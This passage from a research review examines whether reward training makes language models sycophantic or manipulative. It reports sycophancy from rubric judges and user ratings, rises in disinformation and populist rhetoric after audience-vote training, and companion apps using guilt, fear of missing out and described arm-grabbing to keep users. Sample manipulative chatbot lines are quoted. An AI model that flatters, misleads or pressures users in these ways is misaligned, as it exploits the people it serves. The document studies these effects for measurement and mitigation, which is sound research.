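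None of the rubrics mentioned sycophancy, but some rewarded something close to it. The social harmony rubric favours responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The opposite rubric rewards factual corrections even when they cause friction.

The training method, called GRPO, generates eight answers to each question and compares them with one another. The judge scores each from 1 to 5, and training then uses

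advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

to decide which answers to make more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation changes what a small preference can do. If one answer beats seven that tie, its advantage is the same whether it leads by one point or by four. The formula with Δ and β therefore can't be applied directly to these scores. A slight preference could have a large effect if it regularly decides between answers that are otherwise equal, but whole-number scores will also hide many slight preferences completely.

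After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised rubrics inappropriately agreed with users on 39.88% of test messages, compared with 36.93% for those trained with the opposite rubrics, a gap of 2.95 points. The emphasised rubric produced more of this agreement than its opposite for all 20 values. A model trained with a neutral judge inappropriately agreed on 37.89% of messages, so about two thirds of the gap came from the emphasised rubrics raising agreement and the rest from their opposites lowering it. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

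These effects are modest, given that the rubrics sometimes reward agreement almost openly and the values were chosen because they were likely to produce it. But the gap was still widening when training stopped, so it is unknown where it would have settled. It was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. With 128 answers per step, the model had practised on about 16,000 questions by step 1,000, roughly half of those available.

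When the experiment was repeated with 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics raised inappropriate agreement (such as "self-expression") and others lowered it (such as "clinical precision"). The main result is therefore evidence that training with a rubric can accidentally make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show how often ordinary rubrics do this.

The outcome measured, agreement, again falls under liking. A few rubrics also touch on other principles. One rewards making the user feel "part of a shared understanding", which resembles unity, and another rewards staying consistent with what the user has said before. But the researchers measured only agreement, so a model could have started writing "people like us" in every answer without affecting the results. Labelling the same answers with a codebook for all seven principles would show whether other tactics grew, with little extra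 work.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Commercial assistants also learn from their users' ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as trying to please users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

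In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward.

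Separately from the failure in the formula, a developer can make a tactic grow by giving more weight to a reward that favours it, even if the penalty for drift stays the same. In an invented example, the main reward subtracts 0.3 points for flattery and user ratings add 0.5. A mix of 80% main reward and 20% ratings penalises flattery by 0.14 points, but an equal mix rewards it by 0.1, although neither reward has changed.

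According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, offline evaluations before release missed the problem and some testers found the model slightly "off", but favourable results from user trials persuaded the company to go ahead. The testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. After the release, users complained that the model was too obsequious. People can evidently prefer a flattering answer in the moment but dislike an assistant that flatters all the time, and a thumbs-up records only their preference in the moment.

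The episode is the best real-world evidence that user ratings can increase praise and agreement. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI also adjusted the model's default personality in the same update, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings. "Urging impulsive actions" is closer to agreement than to scarcity, since it means encouraging a user's rash plan.

### Simulated buyers and voters

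The rewards discussed so far come from judging answers. A company that sells products could instead reward its model for sales, which would bring training much closer to the requests Cialdini studied. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played the audience of 20 invented characters.

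For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions and the audience voted between them. One method trained the model to imitate the winning versions. The other also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A separate language model then checked for false or harmful content. The table shows how often it found any, with a range where the two methods gave different results.

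| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4–2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9–30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5–25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.7–1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2–1.4% |
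| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.0–4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5–6.6% |

El and Zou emphasise relative changes, which can make small differences look large. The 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches out of 1,024. The abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and the method with the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

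The result on populist rhetoric is the most relevant to Cialdini's list. Such rhetoric includes "us versus them" language, such as a candidate's promise to resist "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This resembles the principle of unity because it invites readers to see themselves as members of a threatened group. The match is loose, though, because a statement can attack opponents without claiming any bond with the reader.

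The increases in populism are only 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points, and they may be less precise than they look. When El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, the untrained Llama scored 20.9% instead of 23.0%. An audience can't have influenced a model before training, so this 2.1-point difference probably reflects chance variation in the messages. But populism rose in all eight comparisons across the two audiences, by 6% to 25% in relative terms, so the increases are hard to dismiss as chance.

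Most of the other harms changed less consistently. With the second audience, misrepresentation still rose on average, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation in posts nearly tripled for Qwen in one case and fell for Llama with the first audience. Selection alone can't account for the steepest increases, because a feature can be at most twice as common among the winners of two-way contests as among all the drafts. Qwen's rate rose 2.4 times even when it was trained only to imitate winners. Fine-tuning may have made the model less accurate, or the low starting rate may have been partly luck.

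El and Zou also tested whether real people agreed with the simulated buyers. Participants compared product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to what the simulation predicted. So the preferences Llama was trained to satisfy weren't unique to GPT-4o mini.

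The sales experiment would have been a good place to count appeals to scarcity and social proof, which are common in sales. But El and Zou checked the pitches only for misrepresentation, so phrases like "selling fast" and "our customers love it" could have become more common without being flagged. Another researcher could run the same training in the simulated environments El and Zou released and count all seven principles.

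### Rewarding a change of mind

A reward that measures persuasion directly should be the most likely to favour compliance tactics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models set up to change their minds, and stated their opinions before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move the person's opinion.

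At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the most promising one. With two open Llama models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model's average shift rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Imitating about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain.

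The selected replies also made more factual claims, an extra 1.15 per conversation, and a slightly smaller share of the claims were accurate (a fall of 2.22 points). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that current models persuade mainly by supplying large amounts of information. Their other experiments point the same way:

- Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive.
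- Prompts based on moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic conversation) did *worse* than the simple instruction.
- Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

The false claims seem to have been a side effect. When told to use invented information, the larger Llama model made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive.

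But information probably doesn't explain everything the reward model selected. Across prompts, each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.30 points. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would account for only 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough because claims differ in quality and the relationship may not carry over from prompts to selected replies. The rest could come from better arguments, a better fit with what the person had just said, or social tactics that the claim count doesn't capture. A claim such as "the British Medical Association supports this" might persuade as evidence, as an appeal to authority, or both.

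The reward model helped less with leading commercial models. It made no difference in one study and added 0.80 points in another, where it chose from 20 replies per turn. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so choosing among them makes less difference. Training the models with the same reward might have a larger effect, because training can make rare kinds of reply more common.

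That limit matters for scarcity and reciprocity, because a political conversation offers little occasion for a false deadline or a reminder of a favour. If the model writes such a line in one reply out of 1,000, a set of 12 candidates will contain one only about 1% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that a reward for persuasion favours dense information over the moral and emotional approaches that the researchers tried. It provides almost no evidence about scarcity or reciprocity. Testing those would need a task with something to buy, sign or give.

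## Auditing the rhetoric of finished models

An audit can count the tactics in an assistant's answers, which users can see, even when the company keeps its preference data and reward model secret. But a count can't show where a tactic came from. An assistant that keeps writing "experts agree" may have learned the phrase from web pages, from the example answers used in fine-tuning or from a reward model. It may also be following the system prompt, the instructions a company adds to every conversation, which users normally don't see.

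### Everyday conversations

Poungpeth and colleagues audited how GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 replied to ordinary requests for information and advice. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A simulated user then continued the conversation in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. They ran each combination of question, style and model twice, once with minimal instructions and once with instructions to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

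For comparison, the researchers collected the top comments under the same Reddit posts, 372 in all. The table shows the results under minimal instructions. The Reddit figures for framing and encouragement are calculated from the published gaps.

| Technique | Models' turns (7,657) | Reddit replies (372) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 40 techniques | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
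| Framing | 34.3% | 4.9% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | 10.5% |

Only three of the 7,657 turns contained no technique. That result depends on counting logic as persuasion, which makes even a plain explanation a logical appeal. The labelling instructions also give "Yes, death due to smoking is tragically common" as an example of confirmation bias, because it agrees with the user. Almost any answer to a question would receive one of these labels. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a labelled message isn't necessarily persuasive.

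The published figures give only a wide range for how many turns contained a technique other than logical appeals. At least 31% of the models' turns did (99.96 − 68.9), and nearly all may have, because a turn could have up to three labels. For the Reddit replies, the range is 41% to 63%, so people may have used these other techniques more often than the models did.

The labels are also noisy. The two experts agreed only moderately when every technique had equal weight, and a language model then labelled the full set. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model, prompt and setting on the 53 turns that the experts had labelled, and chose the best one, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. At least one of its labels was apparently right for 98.1% of the turns, but this fell to 73.3% on Reddit comments. Its precision on the turns was only 58.3%, even though a label counted as right if either expert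 had chosen it. Part of the shortfall in precision may come from turns with fewer than three techniques. A gap of a few points between people and models could therefore come from the labelling.

The models rarely used time pressure, which is a form of scarcity, or appeals to what people ought to do. Reddit users relied on both more, and they also made threats, the only technique they used that the models never did. They appealed to negative emotions 10.3 points more often than the models, while compliments were about equally common in both groups.

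Warmth depended heavily on the conversation. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of turns about mental health, and compliments became 16.4 points more common when the simulated user told a personal story. An audit with only factual questions would miss much of this warmth. Among the models, Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11.1 points more often than average, while Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9.2 points more often. Poungpeth and colleagues interpret such differences as a sign that training shapes persuasive style. That is plausible, but the five developers also used different pretraining data and example answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about their reward models.

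When told to persuade, the models mostly used more of the techniques they already used. Logical appeals rose to 77.4%, and framing rose by 18.4 points. Questions that invite the user to reflect fell to 3.7%.

### Cialdini's principles in finished answers

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) used a list much closer to the hypothesis about compliance tactics. They asked 20 models for thoughts on changing religion, writing as a user who had belonged to one faith for life and now felt drawn to another. Fourteen religious and non-religious affiliations gave 182 possible changes, and 3,640 answers across the 20 models. An LLM judge rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

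The researchers then picked 28 answers, four at each rating. Six people rated these answers and highlighted the passages that most influenced them. One of the researchers looked for Cialdini's principles in the highlighted text.

| Principle | Answers out of 28 | How it usually appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and consistency | 23 | Presenting the change as a continuation of the user's values, or suggesting a small first step |
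| Authority | 17 | Religious leaders, scholars, scripture or historical records |
| Social proof | 9 | Remarks that many people have similar doubts or explore other faiths |
| Liking | 7 | Validation and empathy |
| Reciprocity, scarcity, unity | 0 | – |

These numbers probably overstate how common the tactics are. Choosing four answers at each rating over-represents strongly worded ones, and the coder saw passages that had already influenced somebody. The labels were also applied generously. Suggesting that someone attend a service before converting counts as commitment, because a small step can lead to a larger one, but it is also sensible advice. One answer coded for authority mentions a "well-documented history of failed prophecies", which a reader can look up. Only one person coded the answers, so agreement between coders can't be measured. All seven answers coded for liking had ratings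 of 4 or more, so the warm answers were all neutral or encouraging.

The zeros are weak evidence that the tactics are absent. Even if 10% of such answers contained a tactic, a random sample of 28 would include none of them about 5% of the time. An assistant also has little reason to mention a deadline or a favour when answering a question about faith.

Models don't seem to rely on those two principles even when their task is to persuade. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated social networks in which one or two models had to persuade the others to adopt a policy position. A classifier labelled their posts with Cialdini's original six principles, and people who checked its labels judged 87.3% correct. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 relied most on commitment and social proof, while reciprocity and scarcity were marginal. The results are shares of all the labels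 assigned, so they show the mix of principles but not how many posts contained each one. They broadly agree with the counts by Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, in which scarcity and reciprocity were also the rarest principles.

The same experiment shows why auditors should read a model's answers rather than its plans. The models wrote down their reasoning before each post, and only 72.7% of the principles in those plans also appeared in the post. Social proof and commitment were dropped most often. By the second or third round, 94% of messages from the models being persuaded used at least one principle that a persuader had already used. Some of that may be imitation, but with only six principles, a lot of overlap would happen by chance.

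### Why reciprocity appears in one audit and not another

Poungpeth and colleagues found reciprocity, while the study of faith found none. Gemini 2.5 Flash used reciprocity 7.5 percentage points more often than the average for all five models, so it must have appeared in at least 7.5% of Gemini's turns.

The main reason is probably that "reciprocity" has two meanings. For Cialdini, it is the pressure to return a favour. In Zeng and colleagues' list of 40 techniques, which Poungpeth and colleagues used, it means adapting to the other person's arguments or way of speaking, for example by restating what they said. That list has a separate entry for favours. The results fit the second meaning, because reciprocity rose when simulated users sounded hurt or upset. An assistant would naturally respond to such a user with "It sounds as though you felt ignored", but has no obvious reason to remind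 them of a favour.

The sample sizes may also contribute to the difference. If a tactic appears in 7.5% of answers, a random sample of 28 would contain no examples of it about 11% of the time. But a larger sample of answers about faith wouldn't resolve the difference if the two research teams were counting different things. A fair comparison would require applying one definition to both sets of answers.

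### Base models and tuned models

One way to trace a model's habit to its training is to compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the version its developer tuned to follow instructions. Reinhart and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of grammar and rhetoric (summarised in Abbas, 2025, *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*). They gave models 500 words of a human text, had them write the next 500, and counted 66 linguistic features in their output.

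Tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "keeping your files safe", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "preservation", 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama base models wrote more like people than their tuned versions did, so tuning evidently changes a model's style a great deal. Nominalisations can make advice sound more technical without appealing to an expert, as in "redundancy is essential for data preservation".

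Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used a similar method in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* and included a measure called "overt expression of persuasion". It is one of six stylistic dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988, and it reflects grammatical features such as modal verbs and conditional clauses. "You should make a copy tonight, or you will lose everything" would raise the score whether or not the danger was real, while "nine in ten parents have a backup" would hardly affect it.

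Llama 3.1, a base model, matched human English most closely. Most models shifted towards informational, explicit and less abstract writing, but Milička and colleagues don't report a common shift towards persuasion. An older base model, davinci-002, differed significantly from the human texts on the persuasion measure even though it had no RLHF. The score can also differ considerably between the first and second halves of the same human text. These results give little reason to think that tuning generally makes models more persuasive in this grammatical sense.

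The tuned version of Llama 3.1 is an apparent exception. It failed completely on some texts, and those texts received nearly the same scores, including a fairly high one for persuasion. A tester who looked only at the average could mistake these writing failures for a rhetorical habit.

Comparisons like these have three other limitations:

- Tuning usually includes both fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences, so the change could come from either.
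- The base models simply continued the text, whereas the tuned models needed an instruction to match its style, so part of the difference may come from the instruction.
- Recent base models may have learned from web pages that chatbots wrote. Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002 to steel made before nuclear testing, which scientists value because it is uncontaminated.

If a recent base model already writes "What a thoughtful question", it could have learned the phrase from the output of another company's RLHF-trained assistant. A small difference between the base and tuned versions therefore doesn't rule out an effect of human preferences, which could have come from that assistant's training.

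### Apps built for engagement

Appeals to the fear of missing out do appear in products that earn money by keeping people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each of six apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers coded the replies, with very high agreement.

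| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

On average, 37.4% of replies from the first five apps were manipulative. The most common tactic, used in 34.2% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Another 15.5%, or about 6% of all replies from those apps, appealed to fear of missing out by hinting at something the user would get by staying, such as a selfie the chatbot had just taken. This resembles scarcity because the offer seems to depend on staying now, but it also works through curiosity.

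Other replies are hard to place on Cialdini's list. "I exist solely for you" appeals to guilt but doesn't fit reciprocity, since the user owes the chatbot no favour. Some chatbots described physically stopping the user from leaving. A codebook limited to the seven principles could miss these replies, so an audit of companion apps also needs categories for guilt and coercion.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

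| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

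The hint of one more thing kept people talking by making them curious, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back. About three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. In a later experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

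The choice of reward could decide whether training makes such a tactic more common. If a developer rewarded a model for each further message, "before you go" would receive about 15 times as much reward as an ordinary goodbye. If users rated the conversation afterwards, the same line might get no reward or count against the model. Annotators comparing two answers may never see a goodbye, so a tactic can be absent from preference data and still be highly rewarded when the reward is based on engagement.

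### Training or product design

De Freitas and colleagues point to Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, as evidence that the manipulation reflects what an app is designed to do. The contrast with the other apps is suggestive, but Flourish may also differ from them in its underlying model, training and instructions. A company can encourage clinginess by telling the chatbot to act like a devoted partner, without training it to be clingy.

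The choice of characters could also explain some of the results. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend may refuse to let the user go because its character description calls for jealousy. Language models are also trained on plenty of fiction in which people beg one another to stay. The high rates for PolyBuzz and Talkie might therefore reflect which characters are popular more than how the companies trained their models.

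*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, now long out of date, without any product's system prompt. It used 660 prompts in six categories, including sycophancy and favouring the developer's own products. Another category, user retention, covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the model is. Language-model graders found such attempts in 77% of answers on average, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

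So these models claimed friendship without a companion app's instructions. But Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts specifically to draw out such behaviour, so we can infer little from the 77% about ordinary conversations. Claiming friendship is also closer to liking than to scarcity, and none of the six categories covers urgency or fear of missing out.

A recent episode points more clearly to product design. In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT was ending its answers with clickbait that tempted them to keep asking, and some blamed reinforcement learning. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a blog post, reports a test of several GPT-5 models without a system prompt on "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often produced the clickbait on the website. None of the 450 answers contained any. Neither did any of the 864 answers that eight OpenAI, Google and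 Anthropic models gave to varied questions.

The test found no cases in 450 answers, so the true rate on the raking question is probably below 0.7%. The behaviour seems to have started in several models on the website at once, and it had stopped by 17 March. Both facts fit a change to the system prompt better than separate training runs. However, the test didn't repeat the question with the website's system prompt, so this explanation remains an inference. The author also acknowledges that reinforcement learning could have made the models easy to push into this behaviour.

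Plain offers of further help seem to come from the models themselves. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra work in 70.6% of its answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 6.3%. The figures don't show which stage of training produced the difference.

System prompts can have a large effect on a model's style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt from ChatGPT, its writing resembled that of newer OpenAI models more than its own writing under a short prompt. An audit through a developer's API can therefore produce very different results from one on the public website.

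A company's stated goals don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users have done what they came for, but that it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Someone may return because the assistant is useful or because it flatters them, and a company can pursue return visits through features and system prompts as well as through training.

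### Comparing checkpoints of one model

An audit can attribute a model's compliance tactics to the reward only if it compares checkpoints (copies of the model from different stages of training) on the same prompts. It needs at least the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the model after RLHF. Adding the product's system prompt to the RLHF model gives a fourth version. The percentages below are invented.

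| Tactic | Base | Supervised | RLHF | RLHF with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported appeal to experts | 4% | 6% | 14% | 14% |
| Unearned praise | 3% | 20% | 22% | 9% |
| False urgency | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |

In this example, appeals to experts grow mainly during RLHF. Most of the praise comes from the example answers. The system prompt then reduces the praise and introduces false urgency. Auditors who examined only the final product would find all three tactics and could easily attribute them all to RLHF.

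A tactic can become clearly more common during RLHF even if the reward model doesn't favour it. Answers may have become longer, or the tactic may have spread along with something else that scored well. To check, the tester can score matched pairs with the same reward model and measure the tactic's advantage, Δ. Under the earlier formula for ideal training, the tactic's log odds should rise by Δ / β. In the invented table, the odds of an appeal to experts rise from 6/94 to 14/86, a factor of about 2.6. At β = 0.1, an advantage of roughly 0.09 points would explain that rise. If the tester repeats this for all seven principles and plots the change in log odds against Δ, the points should lie near a straight line through zero. Real training will scatter the points, but if tactics with a larger Δ don't tend to increase more, something other than the reward model's preference for them probably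 caused the changes.

The prompts have to give each tactic a chance to appear, so the set should include things to buy, sign or join, and conversations in which the user has already made a promise or is saying goodbye. Base models continue text and may not answer a question. One solution is to present every prompt to all the checkpoints as an unfinished transcript, then repeat the test on the tuned versions in their normal chat format.

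Rare tactics require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 answers from each checkpoint. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. Labelling errors can hide such a small change completely, because

measured share = s × t + f × (1 − t)

where t is the true share of answers with the tactic, s is the proportion of real cases that the labeller catches, and f is the proportion of other answers that it flags by mistake. If s is 80% and f is 1%, a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% appears as a rise from 1.08% to 1.16%. People should therefore read every flagged answer. In the clickbait test, the LLM judge flagged three answers, and the author found on reading them that all three were mistakes.

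Researchers could also test the open checkpoints that Yang and colleagues compared for sycophancy with prompts designed for all seven principles. But comparing growth across checkpoints with reward scores would require a different model, one whose developer has released both its checkpoints and the reward model used to train it.

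## Removing the reward for a tactic

Suppose matched pairs show that a reward model adds half a point when a response contains "experts agree", and the model being trained starts using the phrase more often. The developer can correct the existing preference data, change how the reward is calculated, or collect new comparisons under better conditions, which is the most expensive option. Experiments on these remedies mostly concern refusals, length, sycophancy and factual accuracy. None removes a reward for scarcity, reciprocity or appeals to experts, so their results apply to these tactics only by analogy.

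### Correcting the preference data

Arena votes often went against refusals of toxic requests, and a reward model trained on them picked the right answer to only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%. Movva and colleagues tried the most direct fix, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 training pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on other skills stayed within the original margin of error.

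The fix is cheap because it needs no new annotators. It suits refusals because they were common in the Arena data and it was fairly clear which answer should have won. It is harder to apply to appeals to experts. An answer that says "experts agree" may have won because it was also more accurate, and swapping the preference in that pair would teach the reward model to prefer the worse answer.

In the earlier example, annotators chose the version with "experts agree" in 62 of 100 otherwise equal pairs. Reversing 12 of those choices would produce an even split and remove the bonus. The developer could instead keep every vote and add 24 matched pairs in which the version without the phrase wins, since 62 is half of 124. If the added pairs were split evenly between the two versions, it would take 1,100 of them to bring the win rate down to 51%. New matched pairs cost more than reversing votes,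 but they don't mislabel a better answer as worse, provided the phrase adds nothing.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes how to find suspect labels in HH-RLHF using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a particular behaviour of the reward model. Four people reread the 100 comparisons that this method linked most strongly to sycophancy and judged 55 of the labels wrong, compared with 33 in a random 100. For length bias, the figures were 47 and 13.

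The method finds bad labels much faster than random checking, but swapping every label it flags would be a mistake. For sycophancy, that would correct 55 labels and spoil 45, and for length it would spoil more than it corrected. Somebody has to reread each flagged pair, which adds work.

Developers may need to correct their evaluations too. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's rankings with the swapped votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points. A developer who trains on corrected votes but chooses between models by the original ranking could still select for the old behaviour.

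### Limiting what the reward can favour

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from separate parts that a developer can inspect. They had a language model turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public statement of how the assistant should behave, into 329 rubric items. They used 89 of these, mostly ones on which their test answers varied. The reward is

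β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …

where each g is an LLM judge's score for one item and each β is that item's weight. (These weights are unrelated to the β that sets the price of drift.) To find the weights, the researchers showed each of three open models the whole constitution, had it rank candidate answers, and fitted the weights that best predicted its rankings.

Sycophancy got a positive weight for Gemma 3 12B, one of the three models, although the constitution discourages it. The weight reflects how Gemma ranked the answers, and among answers with similar scores on the other items, it tended to rank the more sycophantic ones higher. Overlap between the items could also have contributed. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. AI models supplied all the rankings, so the result isn't evidence about human annotators.

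The main correction added a penalty for sycophancy to the reward. The researchers used the new reward to pick the best answer from each set of candidates, and fine-tuned the models on those answers. They then asked the models to rate the same text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models, even for arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the judge's sycophancy scores were imprecise.

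In a second version, the researchers fixed the sign of nearly every weight in advance, so that desirable behaviour couldn't have a negative weight or undesirable behaviour a positive one. This rules out a reward for sycophancy like the one in Gemma's original fit, but it doesn't guarantee a penalty. If the rankings favour a positive weight, the fitted weight will usually be zero, and a sycophantic answer can still score higher because of other items. The researchers repeated their experiments with this version and got similar results.

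A developer could add a rubric item for each unwarranted tactic and forbid giving it a positive weight. Leaving an item out can also limit what the reward learns. Gaebler and colleagues altered some preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the trained assistants, while the rubric rewards passed on little. The relevant rubric item recorded whether gender changed the recommendation but not in which direction, so the reward couldn't directly learn the stereotype. Likewise, a rubric without an item for deadlines couldn't reward them directly, but might do so indirectly through an item for motivating advice.

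This approach takes a lot of grading, with Gemma alone producing roughly 2.35 million item scores for the study. The researchers chose from fixed sets of answers, so it is unclear how well the reward would work in reinforcement learning, where a model can discover new answers that exploit the judge. Fein and colleagues instead removed a bias direction from an existing reward model, which takes less work but made some of the model's judgements worse.

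### Changing what annotators see and are asked

If annotators reward citations because they can't check them, the obvious remedy is to show annotators the sources. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. One group worked alone, and nine others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least certain about, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, while raters who saw its search results and quotations from sources were right 73.3% of the time. No other group did clearly better than the unaided raters.

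Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters when the fact-checker was right, but worse when it was wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) similarly found that annotators checking AI-made labels had a weak tendency to under-report errors, and that those who viewed AI favourably left more errors uncorrected.

Practice may help raters as much as sources do. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%, though some of the gain could have come from weaker raters dropping out. By then, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

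In the ten-group experiment, raters judged about 14 sentences an hour. At that pace, checking an answer with ten factual sentences would take about 40 minutes, so a developer would probably have to limit checks to the claims that decide which answer is better. The raters judged accuracy without choosing between answers, so the results don't show whether better-informed annotators would stop preferring a confident wrong answer.

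Jain and colleagues didn't test the effect of extra time. The experiment by Wen and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because the misled evaluators had only three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program.

The instructions given to annotators can also influence their choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes through a simple game in which a vehicle collects coins and heads for a goal. They trained some people in a rule that favours the route that earns more points, and others in a rule that favours the route with better decisions. Both groups followed their rule closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, significant only in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new game, training in one of the rules had no effect,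 possibly because the task was too tiring.

For AI answers, the instruction might be "First decide which answer is more accurate, and ignore how sure each one sounds." None of these experiments tests such an instruction, but the design of *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) could be used to test it. That study randomly gives explanations a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not they contain an error. If annotators given the new instruction still miss more errors in the confident versions, the instruction has not solved the problem.

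LLM judges may need to be told explicitly to ignore tone. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 126 scientific papers, and the gap between confident and hedged wording stayed large under three neutral rewordings of its prompt. When told to give weight to style, the model began to favour native-sounding English. It can evidently act on an instruction about style, so an instruction to ignore tone is worth trying.

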